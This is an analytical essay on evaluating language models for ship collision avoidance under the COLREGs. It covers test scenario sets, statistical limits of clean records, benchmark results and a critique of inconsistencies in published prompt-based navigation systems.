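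They leave the pass mark to the certifying authority. In a later DNV paper, *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) object that testers cannot tell what is acceptable from a score without a pass mark. Their scores run from −1 to 1. A score above zero means that the ship met the requirement, and one just above zero means that it only just did. They suggest that the stand-on vessel should hold its course until the target is seven minutes from the closest point of approach. It may manoeuvre after that, and must do so from five minutes. The target should never get within two minutes. These figures are examples, which testers can adjust to the ship and the location.

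Scores for separate rules can also conflict. In the paper's demonstration, the own ship must turn to starboard for an oncoming target and hold its course for another approaching from its port side. A poor score for Rule 17 in such a case does not prove poor seamanship.

### The opinion of experienced captains

A captain can judge what these scores leave out, such as whether an officer on the other ship would have understood the manoeuvre or whether Rule 2 justified departing from the rules. Captains also know customs such as the "Law of Gross Tonnage", which Woerner and colleagues mention, by which small craft generally keep clear of large merchant ships even where the rules give the small craft priority.

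Captains are imperfect judges of compliance. The first DNV paper cites research showing that several navigators follow informal rules instead of the COLREGs, so a captain may approve of a familiar manoeuvre that breaks the COLREGs. Experts also often disagree about crowded encounters. A careful test would have several captains judge each track independently, without knowing whether a person or a program produced it, and would report how often they agreed. The captains should see the track before they see any explanation from a language model, because a fluent one could sway them.

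*Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues that simulation-based testing needs automatic evaluation because no panel can review thousands of runs. Captains could still check a sample of the scores and show where the scoring settings are wrong.

### The Imazu problems and the DNV scenarios

Results are easier to compare if studies use the same encounters. The best-known set is the 22 Imazu problems, which Imazu proposed in a 1987 doctoral thesis. Each problem is a pattern of ships on converging courses, such as one target ship ahead and another crossing. Four of the problems have one target ship, seven have two and eleven have three.

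Tests that use the same patterns can still differ. In *CORALL*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem set the own ship's speed at 25 knots and the targets' at 10, and adjusted the starting positions to bring the initial DCPA close to zero. Their language-model system avoided a collision in all 22 problems, but in their version problems 5 and 8 are almost the same encounter. The only difference is that the oncoming ship starts 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 metres) further away in problem 8.

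Pedersen and colleagues see two drawbacks in the Imazu problems. The starting conditions are fixed, although a small change in speed, course or position can completely alter a program's behaviour. And all the ships in a problem would collide at the same place and time, which is unlikely at sea.

The 55 scenarios designed at DNV avoid the second drawback by having the targets reach the own ship at different times. The set uses five encounter types: head-on, crossing as the give-way vessel, crossing as the stand-on vessel, overtaking, and being overtaken. Five scenarios have one target, and 15 have two, covering every possible pair of types, including pairs of the same type. The remaining 35 have three targets, which matches the number of possible combinations of three. In one two-target scenario, one ship crosses from 45° on the starboard bow and another from the port side, so the own ship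 must give way to the first and stand on for the second.

The designers also drew on historical traffic and interviews with experienced navigators. They intended the set as a quick "pre-screening" of basic functions. A program is ready for further tests once it passes every scenario, and any failure needs to be corrected first. For the further tests, DNV provides a free generator that varies speeds and bearings and can add shallow water.

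The Dutch research institute MARIN has built a simulation testbed that can run such scenario sets. According to MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), it assesses safety, COLREG compliance and operational performance separately. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported that Robosys had run its navigation software there on the 55 DNV scenarios, along with tests involving dense traffic, fishing vessels, near-shore navigation and random encounters. MARIN obtained performance scores, but the article does not give them.

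Both standard sets leave out much of the rulebook. They contain only encounters between power-driven vessels in sight of one another, so they do not test the fog rule, the priority of fishing vessels or the rule for narrow channels. They also specify how the targets start but not how they react. Testers often have the targets hold their course and speed, as in the 2025 DNV demonstration. An oncoming ship that never turns breaks Rule 14, but it is easy to predict. One that turns to port at the last minute, as *Kiveli* did, is a much harder test.

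Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025), in *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*, try to fill some of these gaps with 19 real collisions from South Korean waters, seven of them in port. They reconstruct the tracks of the colliding ships and nearby ships that may have influenced them, then swap the ships' roles to create more encounters. The cases include changes of speed, a 4.5-knot current and visibility down to one nautical mile. The set still excludes collisions with fishing vessels and pleasure craft, and the researchers present it as a complement to the standard sets.

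### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that each run is an independent random draw from the encounters a ship will meet, and that the program fails with probability *p*. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves possible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
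|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 55 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A program that failed in one of every eight encounters would still have about a 5% chance of solving 22 out of 22. Even 55 successes out of 55 are compatible with a failure rate of 5%, or one failure in every 20 encounters.

These figures do not apply directly to the Imazu or DNV sets, because their designers did not draw the scenarios at random. They chose them to cover types of encounter, not to match how often each type occurs at sea. The scenarios are harder than ordinary traffic in that every target is on or near a collision course, but easier in that they omit fog and erratic targets. They also resemble one another, so a program that handles one will probably handle similar ones, and 22 successes therefore provide less information than they would if the scenarios were unrelated.

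Developers also know the scenarios in advance. *Automatic ship collision avoidance using deep reinforcement learning with LSTM* (Sawada, Sato and Majima, 2020) used the Imazu problems to train its program. If that program solves the same problems again, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new encounters. The same applies if a developer keeps editing a language model's prompt until all 22 runs succeed. A fairer test would use encounters the developer has never seen, drawn at random from a stated range of speeds, bearings and visibility. The formula would then hold only for that range. Pedersen and colleagues warn that some situations may arise only after 10, 100 or even 1,000 years of operation.

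### Why the same encounter needs several runs

Most older collision-avoidance programs give the same output for the same input, but a language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely words. Agyei and colleagues set it to 0.1 "to ensure deterministic and consistent decisions", but at a low temperature the model can still pick less likely words, only less often.

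Suppose a model outputs "starboard" with a probability of 60% and "port" with 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power, from 1.5 to about 58, so "port" still has a 1.7% chance. CORALL prompts its model for a decision once per second. If these probabilities stayed the same for ten minutes, the model would output "port" about ten times in 600 decisions. Most decisions will be less evenly balanced, but a single wrong turn changes the ship's position and therefore every later prompt, so two runs that start identically can end differently. Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding differences on a provider's servers can change an answer.

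One run per scenario can miss a serious weakness. If a model fails a particular encounter half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five runs reduce that to 3%. If it fails one time in ten, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeated runs measure how consistent the model is in one encounter but don't test it in new ones, so running 22 scenarios ten times each is not equivalent to running 220 different scenarios. Testers also need to vary the starting positions and the wording of the prompt, and to report results for each scenario, because a model that always fails one Imazu problem and always solves the other 21 has an average success rate of 95%.

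## How well do general-purpose models know and apply the rules?

A model that recommends turning to port to avoid a ship crossing from starboard may not know Rule 15, or it may know the rule but have put the other ship on the wrong side. Adding the text of the rule to the prompt could correct the first fault but would do little for the second. Researchers have mostly tested knowledge with examination questions, and application with simulated encounters, video and charts.

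### Examination questions

*Application of Large Language Models and Assessment of Their Ship-Handling Theory Knowledge* (Pei, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions like those in China's qualifying exams for officers of the watch, the officers in charge of the bridge. The researchers could not obtain the official questions, so they collected 814 in English and 706 in Chinese from public websites. Candidates need 80 points out of 100 in ship steering and collision avoidance, and 70 in the other subjects. On the English questions, only OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above 80. The table shows results for six of the models.

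| Model | English questions | Chinese questions, instructions in Chinese | Chinese questions, instructions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| GLM-4 | 67.9% | 52.6% | 52.0% |
| ERNIE-4.0 | 67.4% | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.6% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen-turbo | 55.4% | 59.9% | 47.2% |

GPT-4o therefore passed only the English set. Language may not be the reason, because the two sets contain different questions, and translating the instructions changed its score on the Chinese set by less than one point. In a sample question from the Chinese set, the correct answer is for a ship being overtaken to give up part of the channel and slow down. This is normal in a narrow channel, where the ship ahead may have to make room, but in open water Rule 17 requires that ship to keep its course and speed. A model that had learned only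 the open-water rule would get this question wrong.

Even in English, GPT-4o gave 114 wrong answers. Its score covers ship handling in general, so it could be better or worse on the collision rules alone. None of the questions included a picture or video of a traffic situation. Because the questions came from public websites, some may have been in the models' training text. On the other hand, the models were prompted to output only the letter of the answer, which left them no room to reason in writing.

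More recent results cover a related rulebook, the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, which governs how ships carry hazardous cargo. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models in April and May 2026. On 520 multiple-choice questions, weighted by their importance for safety, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 up to 90.7%. The researchers estimate that people who had just taken a course on the material averaged 83.8%. They keep the questions and answer key private, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

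Turning on reasoning at its lowest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 71.9% to 90.1%. A test that allows only a letter as the answer, as Pei and colleagues' did, may therefore understate what a model can work out.

High averages also hid weak areas. Across all models, scores averaged 82–85% on the easiest topics, such as classifying and documenting cargo, but only about 50% on where to stow dangerous goods and how to keep incompatible ones apart on board, where a mistake can start a fire. When Thomas and colleagues asked which section of the Code contained the answer to a question, the best score was 36.8%. A model that answers correctly may therefore still be unable to cite the right provision.

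These figures don't carry over directly to the COLREGs, whose text recent models probably know better than the Code's. The COLREGs are far shorter and have changed little since 1972, while the Code changes every two years. But the uneven scores suggest that a high average on a COLREGs test could still hide a weakness on the stand-on vessel's changing duties or on the fog rule.

### From the rule to the manoeuvre

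*COLREG 2* ended with its Swedish researchers sceptical that suitable avoidance algorithms would arrive soon. ChatGPT appeared shortly afterwards, and *COLREG 3* (Sanchez Heres, Weber and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up pre-study with Linnaeus University and the research institute RISE, explored whether models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 could help officers identify and resolve complex traffic situations. The researchers were optimistic because these models, unlike the earlier algorithms, could interpret complicated texts and, to some extent, reason about them. This ability is a good reason to test language models, but it doesn't show that their manoeuvres comply with the rules.

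*Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* (Silwal and Dubey, 2025) compared the manoeuvres chosen by ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in five multi-ship scenarios. Silwal and Dubey ran ten trials per condition and measured the collision rate, the distance travelled and whether each action complied with the rules. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's results depended on how clear the prompt was. All three models were limited in their ability to make decisions consistent with the COLREGs. Avoiding a collision did not guarantee compliance, as in the earlier crossing example, where a turn to port kept the ships apart but broke Rule 15.

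Ten trials per scenario can reveal a large effect of the prompt but not a moderate one. If a model complied in all ten runs with the detailed prompt, it would have to fail at least five of ten with the minimal prompt for the difference to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.03, Fisher's exact test). With four failures, *p* is 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. Combining the five scenarios would give more statistical power, but would hide opposing effects if a prompt improved compliance in one encounter and reduced it in another.

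A later master's thesis, *Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for COLREGs-Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel Navigation* (Silwal, 2026), concludes from simulations that zero-shot prompting, which gives the model instructions but no worked examples, is not enough for reliable navigation. The model made better and more consistent decisions when the prompt included information about how the situation had developed over time. The final design also checks the model's decisions against programmed rules, so its success in complex scenarios does not show what the language model can do alone.

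*WaterVideoQA* allows a rough comparison of knowing the rules with deciding how to act. Its 3,673 questions about video clips from rivers, harbours and the sea include some on navigation rules and others on what a vessel should do. A separate language model scored each answer by how closely it agreed with a reference answer. VideoAgent and OmAgent are existing video-analysis systems that the researchers ran on general-purpose models without fine-tuning. VideoAgent scored 0.465 on the knowledge questions and 0.360 on the action questions, and OmAgent scored 0.438 and 0.352.

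The gap is in the expected direction, but the two groups contain different questions, and the action questions may be harder. The score also measures agreement with a written answer, not the safety of a manoeuvre. In one head-on encounter, where Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard, an ordinary vision model gave only a vague, passive suggestion. Such an answer might earn partial credit for its wording even though an officer could not use it to steer.

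### Charts and traffic lanes

The right manoeuvre also depends on what the chart shows. A turn to starboard requires enough water on that side, and Rule 10 requires a ship in a traffic lane to follow the lane's general direction of traffic. *ENC-Bench* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image-capable models on 20,490 questions about 840 American electronic charts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 47.88% correctly overall, and all ten had significant difficulty with spatial reasoning and decision-making.

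The decision-making part has three tasks. In the first, the model must choose the correct direction of travel along a marked track. In the second, it must judge whether a ship can safely cross an area, which requires the shallowest depth to exceed the ship's draught by more than two feet. In the third, it must find the nearest mooring place for a disabled ship.

The supplement to *ENC-Bench* analyses six of these decision questions in detail, each answered by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. All 18 answers were wrong. The researchers attribute 12 errors to misreading the image, four to faulty reasoning, one to missing knowledge of chart symbols and one to not following the instructions. They chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the results don't show how often the models fail. But they suggest that many wrong decisions began with a misread chart, before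 the models applied any rule. None of the tasks involves a moving target ship, and the researchers note that still images cannot test collision avoidance over time.

*ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026), a newer chart test, includes a task based on Rule 10. Ten open-weight models had to judge from a chart whether a ship travelling between two points would be going the right way. Random guessing would score 33%. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model tested, scored 60.4%, while two older ones, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and KimiVL-16B-Instruct, scored about 80%.

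The two older models probably did better on the traffic-lane questions because one answer was correct for most of the questions and they tended to give it whatever the chart showed, not because they understood the lanes better. A program that always turns to starboard can look competent for the same reason. The older models can hardly have compared the ship's direction with the lane's, since they scored only 15.8% and 17.3% on plain questions about the direction from one marked point to another, against 83.1% for Qwen3.8-27B.

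### Why the models go wrong

One likely cause is that the models do geometry in words. Finding DCPA takes several steps of vector arithmetic, which an ordinary program carries out exactly. A language model that answers immediately must get the result from the limited computation it performs for each word. If it writes out the steps first, it can do more computation and reread its intermediate results.

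The bearing task in *ENC-Bench* offers some evidence for this. The models had to estimate the compass bearing from one marked point on a chart to another. The table below includes two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Within 5° | Within 10° | Within 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 16.2% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 28.0% | 46.9% |
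| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard version | 9.7% | 19.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.9% | 11.7% | 25.2% |
| Random guess | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% |

Errors of this size can change which ship has to give way under the COLREGs, as a 10° change in the heading of the slower ship on the port bow did in the earlier example. Even the best model here was off by more than 10° in two-thirds of its answers. On a real bridge, however, radar and AIS provide bearings as numbers, so these results apply mainly to models that work from images.

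Reasoning also improved the bearing estimates of the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, raising the share within 20° of the true bearing from 26.4% to 44.1%. But it did not consistently improve distance estimates. The share within 20% of the true distance rose from 16.7% to 20.3% for the larger model but fell from 12.8% to 4.9% for the smaller one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model work out the rough direction before it gives a number, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A more direct test of the geometry explanation is to compare the same model with and without a calculation tool, as researchers have done with GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

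Confusion between reference frames is another possible cause. Port and starboard depend on where a ship is pointing, while compass bearings and charts are fixed to north. Suppose the own ship is heading 200°, roughly south-south-west, at 12 knots. A target 4 miles away on a bearing of 250° is heading 110° at 14.3 knots, and the two are on a collision course. On a chart with north at the top, the target is to the west, on the left of the own ship. But the own ship is pointing down the chart, so the target is 50° off its starboard bow and it must give way. A model that takes left on the chart to mean port would tell the own ship to stand on.

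A tester could detect this error by rotating the whole encounter. If the own ship heads north instead, the target lies on a bearing of 050° and heads due west. The rules still apply in the same way, so the model's answer should stay the same. If it changes, the compass directions are causing the error. Without results from such a test on ships, this explanation remains a conjecture.

The chart evidence on reference frames is mixed. Cheng and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in locating a point is converting its position in the image to latitude and longitude. With a tolerance of 200 pixels, seven of the ten models were less accurate in latitude and longitude than in image coordinates. But with a tolerance of 500 pixels, all ten were more accurate in latitude and longitude, which would be unexpected if conversion were the main difficulty.

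There is stronger evidence that some models fail because they do not establish the relevant facts. Pyo and colleagues asked models whether a change to a chart was critical for safe navigation, with and without true facts added to the prompt. Without added facts, accuracy was 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Facts about what the chart symbols meant raised it to 65.3%, and facts about where things lay relative to one another raised it to 63.9%. Both together raised it to 81.0%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The models could evidently use the facts but often failed to extract them from the chart. They still got about one case in five wrong when given both kinds of fact.

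In the same experiment, accuracy fell to 49.7%, no better than chance, when the researchers added a true but irrelevant fact. This weakness could matter in busy waters, because the description of a real encounter will usually contain many such facts, for instance about ships that are moving away. The chart test doesn't show how much they would distract a model that is choosing a manoeuvre, but a tester could find out by adding harmless ships to an encounter and checking whether the answer changes.

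Pei and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly by giving models the same 706 Chinese questions with equivalent instructions in Chinese and in English. Qwen-turbo answered 423 questions correctly with the Chinese instructions and 333 with the English ones. Some answers would have varied anyway, because the model chose its words partly at random, but a difference of 90 questions is far too large to be chance. Llama 3 70B answered 46 more questions correctly with the English instructions than with the Chinese ones. Pei and colleagues suggest that the languages in each model's training text explain the pattern. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it.

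Silwal and Dubey designed the three prompt levels in *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* to differ in both the information available and how it is communicated. DeepSeek's sensitivity to the prompt level could therefore come from the wording, missing facts or both.

Random word choice, described earlier, is known to make answers vary between runs, but many tests cannot show how often it changes a manoeuvre. Thomas and colleagues, for example, put each question to each model configuration only once. Some of the inconsistency may come from deciding afresh each time, which could explain the improvement Silwal found with temporal context, though this is still conjecture. A model that sees only the present positions has no record of having called an encounter head-on a minute earlier. In a borderline case like that of *Kiveli* and *Afina I*, it could switch to the crossing rule and back, although the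 courts require the first classification to stand.

The rule-retrieval system in *WaterVideoQA* helps in encounters between two vessels, but the researchers report that conflicts among several remain difficult. They attribute this to the language model generating its answer one word at a time. A model may commit to a turn for the first ship before considering the second. The researchers did not compare this explanation with others. The difficulty might equally come from the rules, which can give one ship incompatible duties towards two others.

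### The models of late 2026

Most of these results come from models far weaker than the best ones now available. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and the tests of 2026 models cover dangerous goods and charts. Nobody appears to have published a test of how the leading models of late 2026 handle COLREGs encounters.

The chart results suggest that a model family should be retested with each new release, because old scores can quickly go out of date. On the questions about direction in *ENC-QA*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 46.4% and the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.1%. Part of the difference may come from the models' design, because the older one uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each word.

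The newer model was better at geometry but no better at judging whether a chart change was critical for safety, even though that judgement depends on geometry. It scored 59.7%, compared with 60.2% for the older model. A recent model may no longer confuse port with starboard and still choose the wrong manoeuvre, so developers need to test the two abilities separately each time they change the model.

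## Does writing the rules into the prompt make the model follow them?

The easiest way to make a general-purpose model follow the COLREGs is to write them into its prompt, which requires no training data or access to the weights. Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem have tried this twice, each time with a model directing a simulated ship. In *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs* (2025), they used OpenAI's GPT-4 against one target ship at a time. Their second system, CORALL, published in the *IEEE Journal of Oceanic Engineering* in July 2026, uses the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano and handles up to three targets.

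The papers report success in every scenario, but several of the example decisions they print conflict with the rules, the systems' own limits or simple geometry.

### From the prompt to the rudder

Both systems run the same loop once per second. Ordinary software calculates the range, DCPA and TCPA of each target and combines them into a risk index between 0 and 1. It puts these numbers into a prompt that also contains the rules. The model outputs an encounter type or rule, an action and an explanation. The software then converts the action to +1 for a turn to starboard, −1 for a turn to port, or 0 for standing on. A conventional steering program uses that number to set the heading and updates the rudder command 100 times a second.

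In the first system, the prompt includes instructions on how to interpret the target's relative heading, what each rule requires and which values count as critical. GPT-4 had no extra training on maritime data. Between calls, the software stores the encounter type, the current action, whether the ship is turning and when the manoeuvre began, and includes them in the next prompt. This memory is meant to stop the model from switching back and forth. Silwal found an improvement with temporal context, which suggests that the memory helps.

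CORALL's prompt has a fixed part and a changing part. The fixed part sets out the collision rules (Rule 8 and Rules 13 to 17), how to interpret bearings and risk, and what to do when meeting head-on, crossing or overtaking. The changing part lists each target's risk, distance, bearing, DCPA and TCPA, along with the recent history. It omits vessel type and visibility, so the model lacks the information needed to determine when fishing vessels have priority or the fog rule applies.

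Agyei and colleagues also added corrections of earlier mistakes to CORALL's memory during development. They call this supervised training, but it leaves the weights unchanged and only gives the model more text to read. If the corrections came from runs of the Imazu problems, CORALL's later success on those problems would be less impressive.

The model must answer in at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), giving the rule first, then the action and then the explanation. A language model writes in order, so it chooses the action before it writes the explanation. The explanation may describe the situation accurately, but it cannot be the reasoning that produced the action.

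The risk index averages three scores:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{f(|\text{DCPA}|) + f(|\text{TCPA}|) + f(R)}{3}$$

*R* is the range, and *f* turns each quantity into a score that falls from 1 to 0 along a smooth curve between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \le a \\ 1 - 2\left(\frac{x-a}{b-a}\right)^2 & a < x \le \frac{a+b}{2} \\ 2\left(\frac{x-b}{b-a}\right)^2 & \frac{a+b}{2} < x < b \\ 0 & x \ge b \end{cases}$$

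In CORALL, the limits are 0.2 and 0.5 nautical miles for DCPA, 1 and 4 minutes for TCPA, and 0.1 and 0.3 nautical miles for range. In the crossing from the first section, where the ships will collide in 15 minutes, DCPA scores 1 and the other two score 0, so the risk is 0.33. It stays at 0.33 until four minutes before the collision, then climbs to 0.67 over the next three minutes. The index therefore doesn't show the model that urgency is growing during the period when a give-way vessel should act under Rule 16.

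The steering program adds a second delay. It adds the following avoidance turn to the heading that would keep the ship on its route:

$$\psi_{\text{avoid}} = K_{\text{dir}} \times 2 \times w_R \times w_\beta$$

*K*_dir is the +1, −1 or 0 from the model's answer. The weight *w*_β is 1 for a target dead ahead and about 0.5 for one on the beam. The weight *w*_R follows the same curve as *f*, with limits of 0.1 and 0.5 nautical miles, so it is zero for any target more than half a mile away. If the model outputs "turn to starboard" for a target three miles away, the ship will therefore not turn.

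If the result is in radians, as the other formulas imply, the formula gives a turn of 0.6° for a target dead ahead at 0.48 miles, 14° at 0.40 miles and 57° at 0.30 miles. The turn reaches 30°, which common practice often requires, only at 0.36 miles. In CORALL's head-on test the ships close at 35 knots, so at that distance they have 37 seconds before they would collide. Agyei and colleagues say the manoeuvre takes effect around 500 seconds into this test, which roughly fits the formula, under which the turn could begin after 566 seconds.

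Ships passed about 0.6 miles apart on average in the Norwegian traffic data that Weber and colleagues cite. CORALL's ship doesn't start to turn until the target is closer than that. No wording of Rule 8 in the prompt could make the ship act "in ample time", because the software that carries out the model's answer causes the delay.

The conversion to a single number loses other parts of the rules too. An output of 0 removes the avoidance turn, and the ship goes back to steering for its next waypoint. On a straight route, it therefore keeps its course, as Rule 17 requires. But after a deviation, or near a planned turn, the ship would change course when it should hold it. The model also cannot order a change of speed, although Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary.

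### What the tests found

Agyei and colleagues tested the GPT-4 system in four encounters with one target, with the own ship travelling at 32 knots. They report that the ship turned to starboard when crossing as the give-way vessel and when meeting head-on, kept its course when crossing as the stand-on vessel, and gave way throughout when overtaking. Four encounters can show that the loop works but are too few to show how often it fails.

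CORALL avoided a collision in all 22 Imazu problems, but 22 successes do not rule out a substantial failure rate. Agyei and colleagues inferred compliance with the COLREGs from the ship's behaviour and did not formally verify it. They acknowledge that the course changes may not match how experienced mariners apply the rules, and that no mariners have assessed the manoeuvres.

Another test checked whether the system is fast enough for real-time use. A laptop simulated the ships in Imazu problem 22, while a Jetson Orin Nano, a small and inexpensive computer, ran the steering program. The steering calculations took 3 milliseconds on average, within the 10 milliseconds available. The language model took 0.64 seconds on average and occasionally more than a second. This delay hardly matters, because a ship at 25 knots travels about 8 metres in 0.64 seconds.

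But the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the small computer reached it over the internet. The test therefore shows that the loop can keep up when the connection is good. It does not show whether the model could run on board or what the ship would do if the connection failed. Agyei and colleagues expect a model on the ship to respond considerably faster, but that depends on its size. MARTIAN, a 14-billion-parameter model designed for shipboard computers, takes 22.4 milliseconds per token, or about 1.1 seconds for 50 tokens.

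The CORALL paper's most informative experiment is an ablation study, which removes or changes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It measured the share of correct decisions in problem 1, a head-on meeting, and problem 15, which has three targets.

| Configuration | Problem 1 | Problem 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk index | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Five reduced versions of the index | 96.7% each | 80.0% each |
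| Minimal prompt | 88.3% | 80.0% |
| Highest-risk ship first | 88.3% | 75.0% |

Even the best configuration got 15% of its decisions wrong in problem 15, or about nine a minute at one decision per second. A run can contain this many errors without a collision because the ship responds slowly to its rudder and the steering program ignores the model's answers while the targets are far away. The researchers treat 80% accuracy as acceptable but don't explain why.

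The minimal prompt gave less detailed instructions, so comparing it with the full prompt is the closest either paper comes to testing the effect of stating the rules. Accuracy was 8.4 percentage points lower with the minimal prompt in problem 1 and 5 points lower in problem 15, but these differences may be noise. All the scores are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 decisions per score, so the drop in problem 15 would be three decisions. The "highest-risk ship first" configuration, which changes how the system ranks targets, also lowered accuracy by 8.4 points in problem 1, even though that problem has only one target. Unless that configuration changed something else as well, scores on the same task can differ by as much as they did between the full and minimal prompts.

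The model was right at least 80% of the time with minimal instructions, so it had evidently learned most of what it needed in training. This may not hold for every model, because *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* found that some depend much more on the prompt than others.

Five reduced versions of the risk index, including one with only DCPA and one with only TCPA, produced identical scores. Agyei and colleagues suggest that the model makes up for the missing information by using the encounter's geometry. Another explanation is that it mostly answers "starboard" regardless of the index. The own ship must give way in both problems, so that answer would usually be correct. The three decisions the paper prints in full are all turns to starboard, and the model never ordered a port turn in the real-time test. An encounter in which the own ship had to stand on would distinguish between the two explanations.

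### The GPT-4 examples

Agyei and colleagues list four critical limits for the first system: a risk of 0.75, a range of 1,000 metres, a DCPA of 250 metres and a TCPA of 60 seconds. They print two crossing decisions.

| | Critical limit | Target on starboard side | Target on port side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Range | 1,000 m | 432 m | 407 m |
| DCPA | 250 m | 258 m | 296 m |
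| TCPA | 60 s | 17 s | 53 s |
| GPT-4's decision | | Turn to starboard | Stand on |

Both encounters breach three of the four limits. GPT-4 still described the risk in the second as "manageable", and the researchers describe that encounter's values as near the critical limits without exceeding them. A misprint in one limit could not explain this, because the risk, the range and the TCPA all breach their limits. If the limits were in the prompt, GPT-4 failed to apply them, although an ordinary program can compare 0.78 with 0.75 in a single line.

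The ship did not necessarily break Rule 17. A stand-on vessel is required to act only when the give-way vessel can no longer avoid the collision alone, and with a DCPA of 296 metres the ships would have missed each other. But the rule probably allowed the own ship to act some time earlier. In the DNV example described earlier, the stand-on vessel must manoeuvre from five minutes before the closest approach. Agyei and colleagues present the decision as evidence of sophisticated awareness, but it could equally be a failure to detect that the target was not giving way.

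The second encounter's TCPA of 53 seconds is also impossible, unless the range is wrong. The distance left to the closest point, measured along the relative track, is the square root of *R*² − DCPA², or 280 metres. Covering that in 53 seconds requires a relative speed of 5.3 metres per second. But the own ship was travelling at 16 metres per second, and the target's heading differed from its own by 125°, so the target was moving partly in the opposite direction. The relative speed must therefore have been at least 16 metres per second, which makes the true TCPA less than 18 seconds. The numbers for the first encounter are consistent and give a target speed of about 10 knots.

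The printed definition of overtaking is also wrong. The paper classes an encounter as head-on if the relative heading is within 6° of zero, as overtaking if it is otherwise within 112°, and as crossing in all other cases. Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it lies *more* than 112.5° from the other ship's bow. Someone seems to have reversed an inequality sign, but correcting it would not fix the definition. The two crossing examples have relative headings of −150° and 125°, so the corrected version would class both as overtaking.

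The problem seems to be that the paper uses one name for two angles. In the examples, "relative heading" can only mean the difference between the ships' headings. Two ships meeting exactly head-on then have a relative heading of 180°, which counts as a crossing under the printed definition, and two ships on the same course count as "head-on". In the right-angled crossing from the first section, the headings differ by 90° and the target's bearing is 45° off the bow. This counts as overtaking under the definition, whichever angle is used. If the target were crossing from port, a ship following the definition would give way when it should stand on.

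The simulated ship nevertheless behaved appropriately in all four types of encounter. Either GPT-4 received a different definition from the printed one, in which case the error is only in the paper, or it received the printed definition but relied on what it had learned in training instead. In the latter case, the ship's compliance would not be evidence that writing the rules into the prompt works.

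### The CORALL examples

Agyei and colleagues print the model's input and answer for one moment in each of three Imazu problems. The table compares the printed risk with the value their formula gives, and its last column shows the relative speed implied by the printed range, DCPA and TCPA. The own ship travels at 25 knots and the targets at 10, so the true relative speed must lie between 15 and 35 knots.

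| Example | DCPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (seconds) | Range (nautical miles) | Printed risk | Recalculated risk | Implied relative speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.26 | −9.24 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 79 |
| Problem 7, vessel 1 | 0.3 | 182.4 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Problem 22, vessel 1 | 0.345 | 102.56 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 11 |

For problem 7, DCPA scores 0.78, TCPA 0.20 and range 0. The average is 0.33, half the printed figure. The range is more than 0.3 miles in all three examples, so it always scores 0 and the risk cannot exceed 0.67. The stated formula therefore cannot produce the printed values of 0.71 and 0.69.

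Different range limits would not reconcile the figures. The printed risks require a range score of about 0.2 at 0.33 miles and almost 1 at 0.48 miles, so a more distant ship would count as more dangerous. This and the impossible speeds suggest that the examples combine values from different moments of the runs, or that the software used another formula. These are probably faults in the paper, not in the model's behaviour. The copy that Agyei and colleagues placed in their university's public repository is labelled "Submitted Version", so the journal's text may differ.

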